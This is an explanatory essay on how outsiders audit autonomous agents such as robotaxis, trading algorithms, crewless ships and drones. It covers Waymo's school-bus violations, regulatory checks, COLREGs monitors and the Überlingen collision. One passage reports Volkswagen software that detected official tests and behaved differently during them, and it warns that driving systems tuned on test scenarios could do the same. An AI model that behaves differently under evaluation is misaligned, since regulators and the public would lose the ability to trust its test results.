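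The change to automated lane keeping in the table shows one careful way to loosen a norm. Regulation No. 157 at first limited such systems to 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice confined them to motorway traffic jams. The amendment raised the limit to 130 but added technical requirements for the higher speeds. Cars approved under the old version could not use the system at those speeds until their makers had shown an authority that it met the new requirements.

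## How can an outsider check which norms an agent follows?

An outsider can read an agent's rules, test its software or watch what it does, and the results may not agree. A carmaker's documents and software may both contain a rule that its cars must wait behind a stopped school bus, yet some cars may still drive past. The maker usually holds the documents, the software and the logs, so regulators depend heavily on what it gives them. A school district in Austin, Texas, had its own evidence because it had put cameras on its buses.

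### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can ask whether the written rule is right, whether the code implements it, and whether the agent follows it when interacting with others. The table applies these questions to a car's following distance.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the written rule right? | The braking rate the maker assumed, and its reasons | Maker, and any authority that asks |
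| Does the code carry it out? | Source code, test results, a record of each version | Maker |
| Does the car behave accordingly among others? | Gaps measured in real traffic | Maker, and anyone with a camera by the road |

Code can carry out a bad rule perfectly, and even correct code doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour will match the rule. A car whose formula requires a 43-metre gap may spend much of the day at 25 metres because other drivers keep cutting in. Someone measuring the gap from the roadside can't tell whether the maker chose a short distance or another driver has just changed lanes.

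When a car has learned part of its behaviour from data, an auditor can't find the rule for that part in the source code and has to run the software to see what it does.

### How authorities check self-driving cars

Under the draft UN Regulation No. 185, an approval authority has five main ways to check a maker's claims, such as a claim that its cars stay stopped for a school bus until the bus turns off its signals.

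| Check | What the authority examines | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | The maker's procedures for finding and controlling risks | A fault that slips through good procedures |
| Assessment of the safety case | The claim about school buses and the evidence for it | Situations the maker did not think of |
| Confirmatory tests | A limited number of runs past a bus | Rare faults |
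| Data recorder | When the system was on, and events such as emergency manoeuvres | A breach that triggers no recording |
| Reporting after release | Incidents and trends that the maker reports | Incidents the maker did not notice |

Confirmatory testing is the only one of the five methods in which the authority produces its own evidence, but it can easily miss rare faults. If a car wrongly passes one bus in every 100, it has about a 60% chance of completing 50 test runs without a mistake. The authority would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake.

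The United States has no approval stage for automated cars. Since 2021 NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, but those reports need not include a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

### Cameras on 519 school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus showing its stop signals. In 2024 the Austin school district installed cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch drivers who didn't. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that violations then fell from at least 10,000 a year to a little over 7,000. Some of the violations in the autumn of 2025 were by driverless Waymo cars.

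Federal regulators first acted after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta in September. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, the company's own monitoring had already detected a car in September that slowed to five miles an hour for a bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October its engineers traced a rise in such events to the software change described earlier, which made some cars set off again to avoid holding up a bus. A later update prioritized staying stopped over keeping out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

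Waymo told the school district on 5 November that updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had followed. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since Waymo did not finish installing the new version until 17 November. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

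Four days later the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo, citing the district's count of 19 incidents and asking whether the company would stop operating during those hours and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed on 5 December to a recall but refused to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

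That month the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. The test could hardly have reproduced everything that happens on a busy road, and it may not have covered what happened in the next case to attract federal attention.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody aboard stopped for a bus picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, records that an employee in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was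 hurt.

The software had done what a cautious designer would want until it relied on a remote employee who was wrong. An auditor who examined only the code could have approved it. The norm the car followed also depended on what the employee could see and how the company had trained them, so an audit has to cover the people as well.

### Counts that don't match

The district knew of 20 incidents by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, and 24 by mid-January. Education Week (2026) reports 23 cases that led the NTSB to open its investigation on 23 January. Atlanta schools recorded six.

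On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first evaluation and opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished the update.

That is hard to reconcile with the district's figures, since it had documented 19 of its 24 incidents by late November 2025. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that the district's published counts leave out, or it counts differently. The public can't find out which, because the agency treats the total as confidential in its filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part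 of that time, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether the remedy worked.

The videos also let outsiders test the company's explanation. Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the videos show cars that never visibly stopped or even slowed, while the recall report describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then went on. If that's right, the fault described in the report can't account for every incident.

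Koopman also compares Waymo with human drivers. The district caught 24 violations by a local fleet of about 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, and he estimates that it caught roughly 1% of the area's human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a taxi is on the road most of the day, while a private car is usually parked. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. The district's cameras catch cars that fail to stop, but the best record of how often Waymo's cars stopped correctly is in Waymo's own logs.

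His stronger comparison is with people who had already been ticketed. District police said about 98% of those who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so the fleet counts as one driver when judging whether it learns from a penalty, and it kept committing violations after being ticketed.

The district had no part in approving Waymo's cars and could not order them off the road. But its bus cameras let it show that the company's first assurance was premature and give federal investigators cases to examine. A city without cameras on its buses might have had as many violations without knowing it.

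### Notices of noncompliance

Police can also be outside observers, but until recently police in California had no way to ticket a car without a driver. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only contact the company.

Since July 2026, officers in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can investigate and restrict or suspend the company's permit. The notice itself carries no fine.

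The main benefit for an auditor is a record of breaches that doesn't come from the company. The record will be patchy, because officers notice only some violations and some police forces will issue more notices than others. It will also cover only breaches of traffic law, so an officer can't issue a notice to a carmaker for choosing a high braking rate in its following-distance formula, because no law sets that rate.

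### Trading firms examine themselves

In the EU, trading firms do much of the auditing of their own algorithms. RTS 6 requires each firm to assess its systems, controls and governance every year. The firm's risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, and its senior managers approve it. The national regulator can ask for the results, but the public doesn't see them.

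The firm must also record when each material change to its trading software was made, who made it, who approved it and what it changed. Such a record helps an investigator find the person responsible, but it doesn't prove that the change reached every machine. Knight Capital's log could have shown a properly approved update in 2012 while one of its eight servers still ran the old code.

The yearly assessment includes a stress test, in which the firm runs its systems at twice "the highest number of messages received and sent" in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. The standard doesn't specify whether to measure the peak per second or per day, which matters if a firm's messages come in bursts. Suppose a firm handles two million messages on its busiest day, 50,000 of them in one second. A test that spread four million messages evenly over eight hours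 would send only about 140 a second.

The stress test shows whether the firm's controls keep working under load, which answers part of the question about code. It doesn't show whether the limits are sensible or how the algorithm affects other traders.

Financial regulators are much better placed than road authorities to study agents' behaviour. Every order on an exchange leaves a timed record that the trading firm doesn't control, while no road authority has a comparable record of every car that approached a junction. In the dispute over IEX's delay, the exchange could show which kinds of firm had traded while its signal was on. But a regulator still has to look at several firms' orders together to find the kind of tacit collusion that Dou and colleagues simulated.

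### Evidence at sea

Under the MASS Code the flag state, or a classification society acting for it, examines the company's risk assessment and test results before it certifies a ship. Surveyors are used to checking steel, engines and equipment in port, but to check how a ship decides when to give way they need simulations or sea trials, and someone has to choose which encounters to include.

Anyone with a receiver can record the AIS signals that most large ships broadcast, and a ship's owner can't easily withhold them. Müller and colleagues list several research projects that use such data to reconstruct encounters. A fishing association could use it to measure how far away a company's crewless ships begin to turn, and compare the results with those for crewed ships.

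AIS has gaps, particularly for small boats, many of which don't carry it. It also doesn't show what a ship's cameras detected, or whether software or a person ashore chose the turn. An accident investigator needs the ship's own logs to learn either.

### Who pays the auditor?

The company being checked often pays the checker. Shipowners choose their classification society, pay its fees and can switch to another. Carmakers in Europe commonly pay for the tests that support an approval, and the testing companies compete for their business. In trading, the firm's own staff write and check its yearly assessment.

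An auditor that can lose a customer has a reason to settle doubtful points in the customer's favour, and words such as "timely" leave many of them. The risk is greater if the auditor helped to develop the method it judges, as could happen if a shipowner asked ABS to certify navigation software based on its own researchers' work. A classification society also has reasons to be strict, because it would soon lose insurers' trust if it certified unsafe ships, and courts can hold it liable. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, French courts held the Italian society RINA liable for its part in the disaster.

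The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows the risk of relying on official tests. The company's diesel cars had passed the laboratory tests required for approval. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit organisation, reported that two of the three cars they tested on ordinary roads far exceeded the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later admitted that its software recognised the official test and fully reduced emissions only during it. A driving system could also behave differently on a test track than on the road if its engineers had tuned it on the test scenarios, even if they had no intent to cheat.

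Outside observers can have interests too. BusPatrol, the company behind Austin's bus cameras, typically earns its money from the fines, so it gains from finding violations. That interest matters less when the accused company can examine and dispute a video.

A sensible arrangement would have makers and shipowners pay into a common fund and let the authority choose the auditor. The industry would still bear the cost, but an auditor would not lose the next contract for reporting unwelcome findings. The authority should also pay for some tests without telling the maker in advance.

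### Monitoring a ship in real time

Software can continuously check whether a ship follows the collision rules if someone has first translated them into formulas. The monitor that Dietrich and colleagues built uses a range of possible positions for the other ship. To find that range, they measured how waves disturbed model vessels in about 100 runs, then simulated thousands of possible movements. From these simulations they calculated regions that should contain the other ship at least 95% of the time over the next 2.5 seconds.

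Suppose the margin for "this is a head-on encounter" ranges from −1.0 to 2.4 across such a region. A positive margin means the condition holds, so the encounter may or may not be head-on. The researchers programmed their ship to turn as soon as the upper figure became positive.

They compared this monitor with two simpler ones in a laboratory pool, using a model tugboat and a model drillship. One of the simpler monitors relied on a single predicted path for the other vessel. The other used the vessels' current positions and the time until they would be closest, as is usual in research on ships. They tested each monitor in 40 encounters, half of them in waves.

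| Monitor | Encounters missed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Range of possible positions | 0 | 0 |
| Single predicted path | 5 | 5 |
| Time to closest approach | 1 | 1 |

The advantage over a single predicted path is fairly clear. The advantage over the usual method rests on one encounter in 40, although the usual method also reacted too early in some runs and too late in others. The pool had a camera system that located both vessels very accurately. Ships at sea have no such system, and the runs never included more than one other vessel.

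A ship's software should turn the ship whenever the upper margin is positive, because an encounter is then possible and an unnecessary turn usually does little harm. An investigator should blame a ship for failing to turn only if the lower margin is positive too, because only then was there an encounter wherever the other vessel was in the region. With margins of −1.0 and 2.4, the ship should turn, but an investigator shouldn't blame it if it didn't.

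### Searching for a breach

An auditor can also look for rule violations in simulation before a ship sails. Müller and colleagues did this with a search that steers a second simulated ship, and they used the results to train a ship's software. Their formula gives each run a margin, which is negative if the ship under test broke the rule. Suppose the rule requires a turn of at least 20 degrees and the ship under test turns 35, for a margin of 15. The search changes the other ship's course and runs the simulation again, keeping the changes that shrink the margin, until the ship under test turns only 16 degrees and the margin is −4.

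The second ship has to obey the rules itself, so that a breach is the tested ship's fault. The search must also avoid runs in which the ships never meet, because the tested ship can't break the formula in them. Otherwise, a maker could truthfully report a million runs without a breach after simulating an almost empty sea. Müller and colleagues therefore have the search create an encounter first and only then reduce the margin. An auditor should ask any maker how many of its test runs contained a real encounter, just as Waymo's violations are hard to interpret without knowing how many buses its cars met.

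Searches of this kind can work without access to the program's code, because they only need to run it and observe the result. A flag state could therefore ask for a working copy of the navigation software in a simulator. That would avoid much of the dispute trading firms had with the CFTC about handing over source code. But a search that finds no breach doesn't prove that none exists, since it may have stopped too soon.

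Both methods also check a ship against a formula that someone chose. Both teams built on Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff's earlier formalisation of the COLREGs, and Krasowski worked on both projects. Sharing formulas makes research results easier to compare, but it would weaken an audit.

Suppose a ship approaches on a nearly opposite course from 12 degrees to the left of the bow. Under Dietrich and colleagues' threshold of 10 degrees, this isn't a head-on encounter, so software that uses the threshold need not turn the ship, and a monitor that uses it reports no breach. A court might decide that a mariner would have been in doubt and should have turned. To catch such errors, the auditor should write a separate formula before seeing the maker's and run both on the same recorded encounters. Wherever the formulas give different results, the flag state has found a point where the maker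 had to interpret the treaty.

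## What happens when agents cross borders or meet agents built to other rules?

A ship or car that crosses a border usually keeps its certificate but has to follow new rules of conduct. The authority that certified it may be far away, while the country it has entered decides which side of the road a car drives on or how fast a ship may go in a harbour. The law divides power between the two differently for each kind of agent.

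| Agent | Who vouches for it | Whose rules of conduct it must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Flag state | The COLREGs, plus local rules in harbours and rivers |
| Car approved under the 1958 agreement | The authority that granted the approval | Traffic law wherever the car is |
| Car sold in the United States | Its maker | State and city traffic law |
| Trading algorithm | The firm that runs it | The rulebook of the exchange it trades on |

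These arrangements can fail when agents that follow incompatible rules meet. Two aircraft collided over Germany in 2002 for that reason.

### Ships in foreign waters

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives three kinds of state some authority over a ship. The flag state registers and certifies it. A port state sets the conditions for entering its ports and can inspect ships there. A coastal state controls its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from shore, but must let foreign ships through if their passage is "innocent", meaning it does not harm the state's peace, good order or security.

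A port state can therefore turn away a crewless ship, but a coastal state probably can't refuse it passage just because nobody is aboard. The convention's list of activities that make passage non-innocent includes weapons practice, spying and fishing, but not sailing without a crew. A coastal state also can't impose its own rules on a passing ship's design, equipment or manning, unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international ones.

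A reluctant coastal state could argue that generally accepted rules still require a crew on board, since the convention requires flag states to put every ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers. The MASS Code allows the master to work ashore, but a voluntary code is weak proof of general acceptance. The argument will weaken if the Code becomes binding.

Friedman notes that the draft resolution accompanying the Code urged coastal states to admit autonomous ships once they were convinced that the ships fully complied with it. Under that wording, each coastal state would judge for itself whether a ship complies, even after the flag state has certified it. Friedman also suggests that passage might not be innocent if a ship's systems unintentionally gathered information or interfered with communications ashore. The convention lists only acts "aimed at" doing these things, so it doesn't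 clearly cover accidents. But a crewless ship may send camera images to a control centre in a third country, and a suspicious navy may doubt that they are used only for navigation.

Local rules cause a more everyday problem. Rule 1(b) of the COLREGs lets an authority make special rules for harbours, rivers, lakes and similar waters, provided they conform as closely as possible to the COLREGs. At sea, one short blast announces a turn to starboard, but under the American inland rules it means "I intend to leave you on my port side", and the other ship agrees by repeating it. Software programmed with only the international meaning would treat the proposal as an announcement and not reply.

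On many American rivers, a ship coming downstream in a narrow channel has right of way over one heading upstream, because the current makes it harder to stop. A crewless ship has to switch rule sets when it crosses a line on the chart, and give the local rules priority over the general ones. A shipowner can avoid some of this switching by keeping a ship in one country's waters. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* was built to operate this way.

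### Accepting another country's approval

If UN Regulation No. 185 takes effect, countries that apply it will accept one another's approvals of self-driving cars without new tests. In January 2026 a Swiss delegate asked whether the draft's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities would also cover authorities that only accept approvals. Britain's delegate replied that it would cover only those that grant them, according to the session reports published by UNECE. This makes recognition easier for small countries, but a government could admit self-driving cars without employing anyone able to assess a safety case. A government that finds that the cars don't match the approved type can notify the authority that approved them and ban their sale and use until the maker corrects the fault. But a mismatch is much harder to show when the standard is to drive like a competent and careful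 driver.

| | How a self-driving car reaches the market | Approvals granted elsewhere | Who writes traffic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | One member state approves the type for all of them | Accepted under the UN regulations it applies | Member states |
| United States | The maker certifies it | Not used | States and cities |
| China | The government admits models under national standards | No duty to accept them | National government, with local rules |
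| Australia | The federal government admits it | Accepted under the UN regulations it applies | States and territories |

Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but issues no type approvals. Its delegate welcomed the drafters' recognition of this and the chance to influence the text. Australia therefore helps write rules that other countries' authorities will apply to cars bound for its roads. This arrangement is reasonable for a country that no longer mass-produces cars, as long as those authorities are careful.

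China belongs only to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition of approvals and, as Sidley points out, lets governments keep stricter rules than the global ones. China's own standards will also be more detailed than the global text. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a safety case accepted in Germany will satisfy Chinese officials, who may expect specific test results.

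### One approval, many traffic codes

Countries that recognise the same vehicle approval still set their own traffic laws. In Germany, a car overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres on country roads. In France, the minimum is 1 metre in towns and 1.5 metres on country roads. A car approved once for both countries needs both sets of figures and must detect when it has crossed the border.

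A maker could simplify this by programming the strictest figure everywhere. A car that always leaves two metres is legal in both countries, but on a narrow French street it will drive slowly behind a cyclist whom other drivers overtake. This approach also fails for rules that have no strictest version, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Driving rules can change within a country, or even within a state. In most of New York State a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City only where a sign allows it. The EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles leaves member states free to regulate how such vehicles operate in traffic and in local transport services, so approval in Germany doesn't entitle a company to run driverless taxis in Lyon.

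In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles, while states regulate traffic, licensing and insurance. If a federal standard covers an aspect of vehicle performance, any state standard for it must be identical. The law firm Sidley wrote in early 2026 that there was no federal regulation specific to automated driving, and that the United States would almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. States had filled the gap with their own permit systems.

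The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. Makers have a good case for one set of vehicle requirements, since a car's sensors are the same in every state. But states can act fast, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. If Congress took such powers from the states, it would need to give NHTSA one that works as quickly. Even under a federal framework, cars would still have to follow each state's traffic code.

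### Trading on a foreign exchange

Markets avoid most of this trouble because a trade happens in one place. If a Chicago firm's algorithm sends an order to Paris, the Paris exchange applies the same price collars and matching rules as it does to a French firm's order. Those matching rules determine which order trades first, even when the algorithms come from a dozen countries.

The firm does need permission to operate there. Depending on its business and the country, this may be a local licence, an exemption, or a decision that its home country's rules are equivalent. Exchanges need equivalence decisions too, and governments can use them as leverage. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty with Switzerland. The Swiss government responded by barring EU venues from trading Swiss shares, though neither side had found a new fault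 in the other's trading rules.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane bound for Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning and his direct phone lines, and he was busy with a third aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone.

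BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds. Both aircraft carried the collision-avoidance system TCAS.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | Controller begins telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instruction to descend, which the crew follow | TCAS instruction to climb, but the crew carry on descending |
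| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instruction to descend faster | |
| 13 | Crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice | |
| 8 | | TCAS instruction to climb faster |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend and the Boeing to stay level. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below the Boeing's original altitude, so the Tupolev would have passed underneath if the Boeing had stayed there. The two TCAS units had coordinated a climb for the Tupolev and a descent for the Boeing. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

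The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. His choice was consistent with their operations manual, which gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Learmount reported in Flight International that Russian authorities confirmed this ranking, which differed from practice in Western Europe and North America. Several pilots from British and Danish airlines and the Royal Air Force said they would probably have made the same choice, although they knew it would break their own procedures. So the written ranking can't have been the whole problem, and a controller's urgent voice was also hard to ignore.

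The international rules helped less than they should have. ICAO (2002), the UN's civil aviation agency, reminded governments in a letter that its 1997 training objectives already told pilots to follow TCAS if the two instructions conflicted. But that guidance was in an attachment to an earlier letter, and BFU found the regulations and manuals as a whole "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". A separate rule barred controllers from interfering once a pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but it didn't help that night because the controller never took in the Boeing's report.

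ICAO also had an earlier warning in January 2001, when two large airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. The investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, 11 days after Überlingen. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the Japanese report prompted the agency to strengthen its procedures while the German investigation was still under way.

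ICAO's amended procedure tells pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may disregard the instruction only if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground come first. ICAO's reasons were that a controller may not know what TCAS has told the crew, and that TCAS coordinates its instructions with the other aircraft. ICAO did not assume that TCAS has better judgement than a controller. When two sources conflict, it makes sense to give priority to the one that is also instructing the other party.

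### Drones and aircraft that don't broadcast

Two aircraft can also follow different rules because they carry different equipment. In August 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a set of rules known as Part 108 for drones that fly beyond their operators' sight. They would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, mostly at low altitude. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) summarises the right-of-way proposal. The drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft

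- was broadcasting its position, through a transmitter called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- was in the controlled airspace around busier airports (Classes B and C);
- was taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- was over one of the most densely populated areas.

Under the FAA's proposed rule, a crop-dusting plane without a transmitter would have to give way to a delivery drone over open farmland. The FAA had considered requiring every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast its position, but decided this would be too costly and burdensome, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*. It planned instead to approve a cheap portable device that pilots could carry to keep the right of way.

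More than half of roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) made the fullest objection. It argued that right of way in the air has long depended on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre, and that many drones, unlike planes, can stop and hover. It also cited a 2017 modelling study in which pilots' chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50% in every case, and below 10% for the sizes that hobbyists fly. The study concerned aircraft near airports, where crewed aircraft would mostly keep priority under the proposal, so it is indirect evidence about farmland, although drones are no bigger there. A pilot flying at 120 knots who first sees a drone 300 metres ahead has about five seconds to avoid it.

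A receiver in the cockpit wouldn't help much either. The drones would not transmit ADS-B data themselves, according to an analysis by the EAA, another pilots' group, quoted in General Aviation News (2025). *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), from the agricultural pilots' association NAAA, warned that many of the provisions would "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft.

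The pilots also questioned who had written the proposal. Many of its ideas came from an FAA advisory committee that reported in 2022. AOPA sat on the committee and says that the committee's industry leaders came solely from the drone community and routinely minimised or dismissed pilots' views. AOPA has its own interest, because it wants drone companies to pay for avoiding its members. But it recorded its dissent at the time, well before the FAA adopted the ideas.

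The drone industry was divided. Ambrose, in *Rulemaking Watch*, describes the comments submitted after the FAA reopened the question for 14 days in January 2026. Many operators supported the change because it would reduce their need for expensive onboard detection equipment. Wing, a delivery company, opposed a duty to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. Amazon, whose delivery drones already carry this equipment, wanted it required on all drones under Part 108. The Commercial Drone Alliance suggested that all crewed aircraft below 500 feet broadcast and that drones keep yielding to them. Balloonists and paraglider pilots replied that they often can't carry the equipment and can't dodge a drone at short notice.

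The best argument for the proposal is cost. A pilot might buy one portable device, whereas every drone would need cameras or radar to detect the few aircraft that don't transmit. But a duty to yield works only if whoever must yield can detect the other aircraft, and the draft puts that duty on a pilot who usually can't. A pilot whose transmitter failed would also lose the right of way without knowing it, and the FAA asked in January whether devices should warn their users of a fault. Requiring drones to detect non-transmitting aircraft everywhere, as AOPA and Amazon both want, would protect the balloonist as well.

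The August 2025 proposal was still the latest published text on 5 December 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and that the law requires the FAA to issue it by 7 December. GAO, the US government's audit office, has found that the FAA still lacks specific plans for getting drones and other aircraft to communicate with one another.

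### One rule set or many?

The strongest argument for a single set of rules is the Überlingen collision. When two agents have seconds to avoid each other, a mixture of two good rules can be worse than either, much as warehouse robots jam when half of them have a new software version. Aviation law reflects this over the high seas, where no state is in charge and ICAO's rules of the air apply without national variations. In its own airspace, a country may depart from those rules if it notifies ICAO.

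The strongest argument for local rules is that conditions differ and local people know them. A worldwide rule that ignored river currents would make a barge heading downstream on an American river yield when it can hardly stop. Local rules also limit the damage from a mistake and let places learn from each other, as several American states did when they copied Idaho's rule on cyclists at stop signs. A single global text doesn't guarantee uniform behaviour. It has to satisfy dozens of governments, and they often agree on a phrase such as "competent and careful" because each can interpret it in its own way.

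Rules most need to be uniform when two agents must follow the same one at the same time, such as which way to turn when ships meet head-on or whose instruction a pilot obeys. States should agree on those rules globally and allow few exceptions. Passing distances, speed limits and delays on slip roads mostly affect local people, who have a better claim to decide them. A visiting car can follow these local rules if it can find them in time.

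Encoding every local traffic rule costs money. If each maker of automated vehicles does it separately, their versions will differ, and some makers may choose not to serve small territories. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act allows ministers to require local authorities to supply their traffic orders as digital data, so every maker could load the same speed limit for the same street. This method suits speed limits and turning bans, but an authority would have to choose a number for a rule such as "pass with care" before it could publish one.
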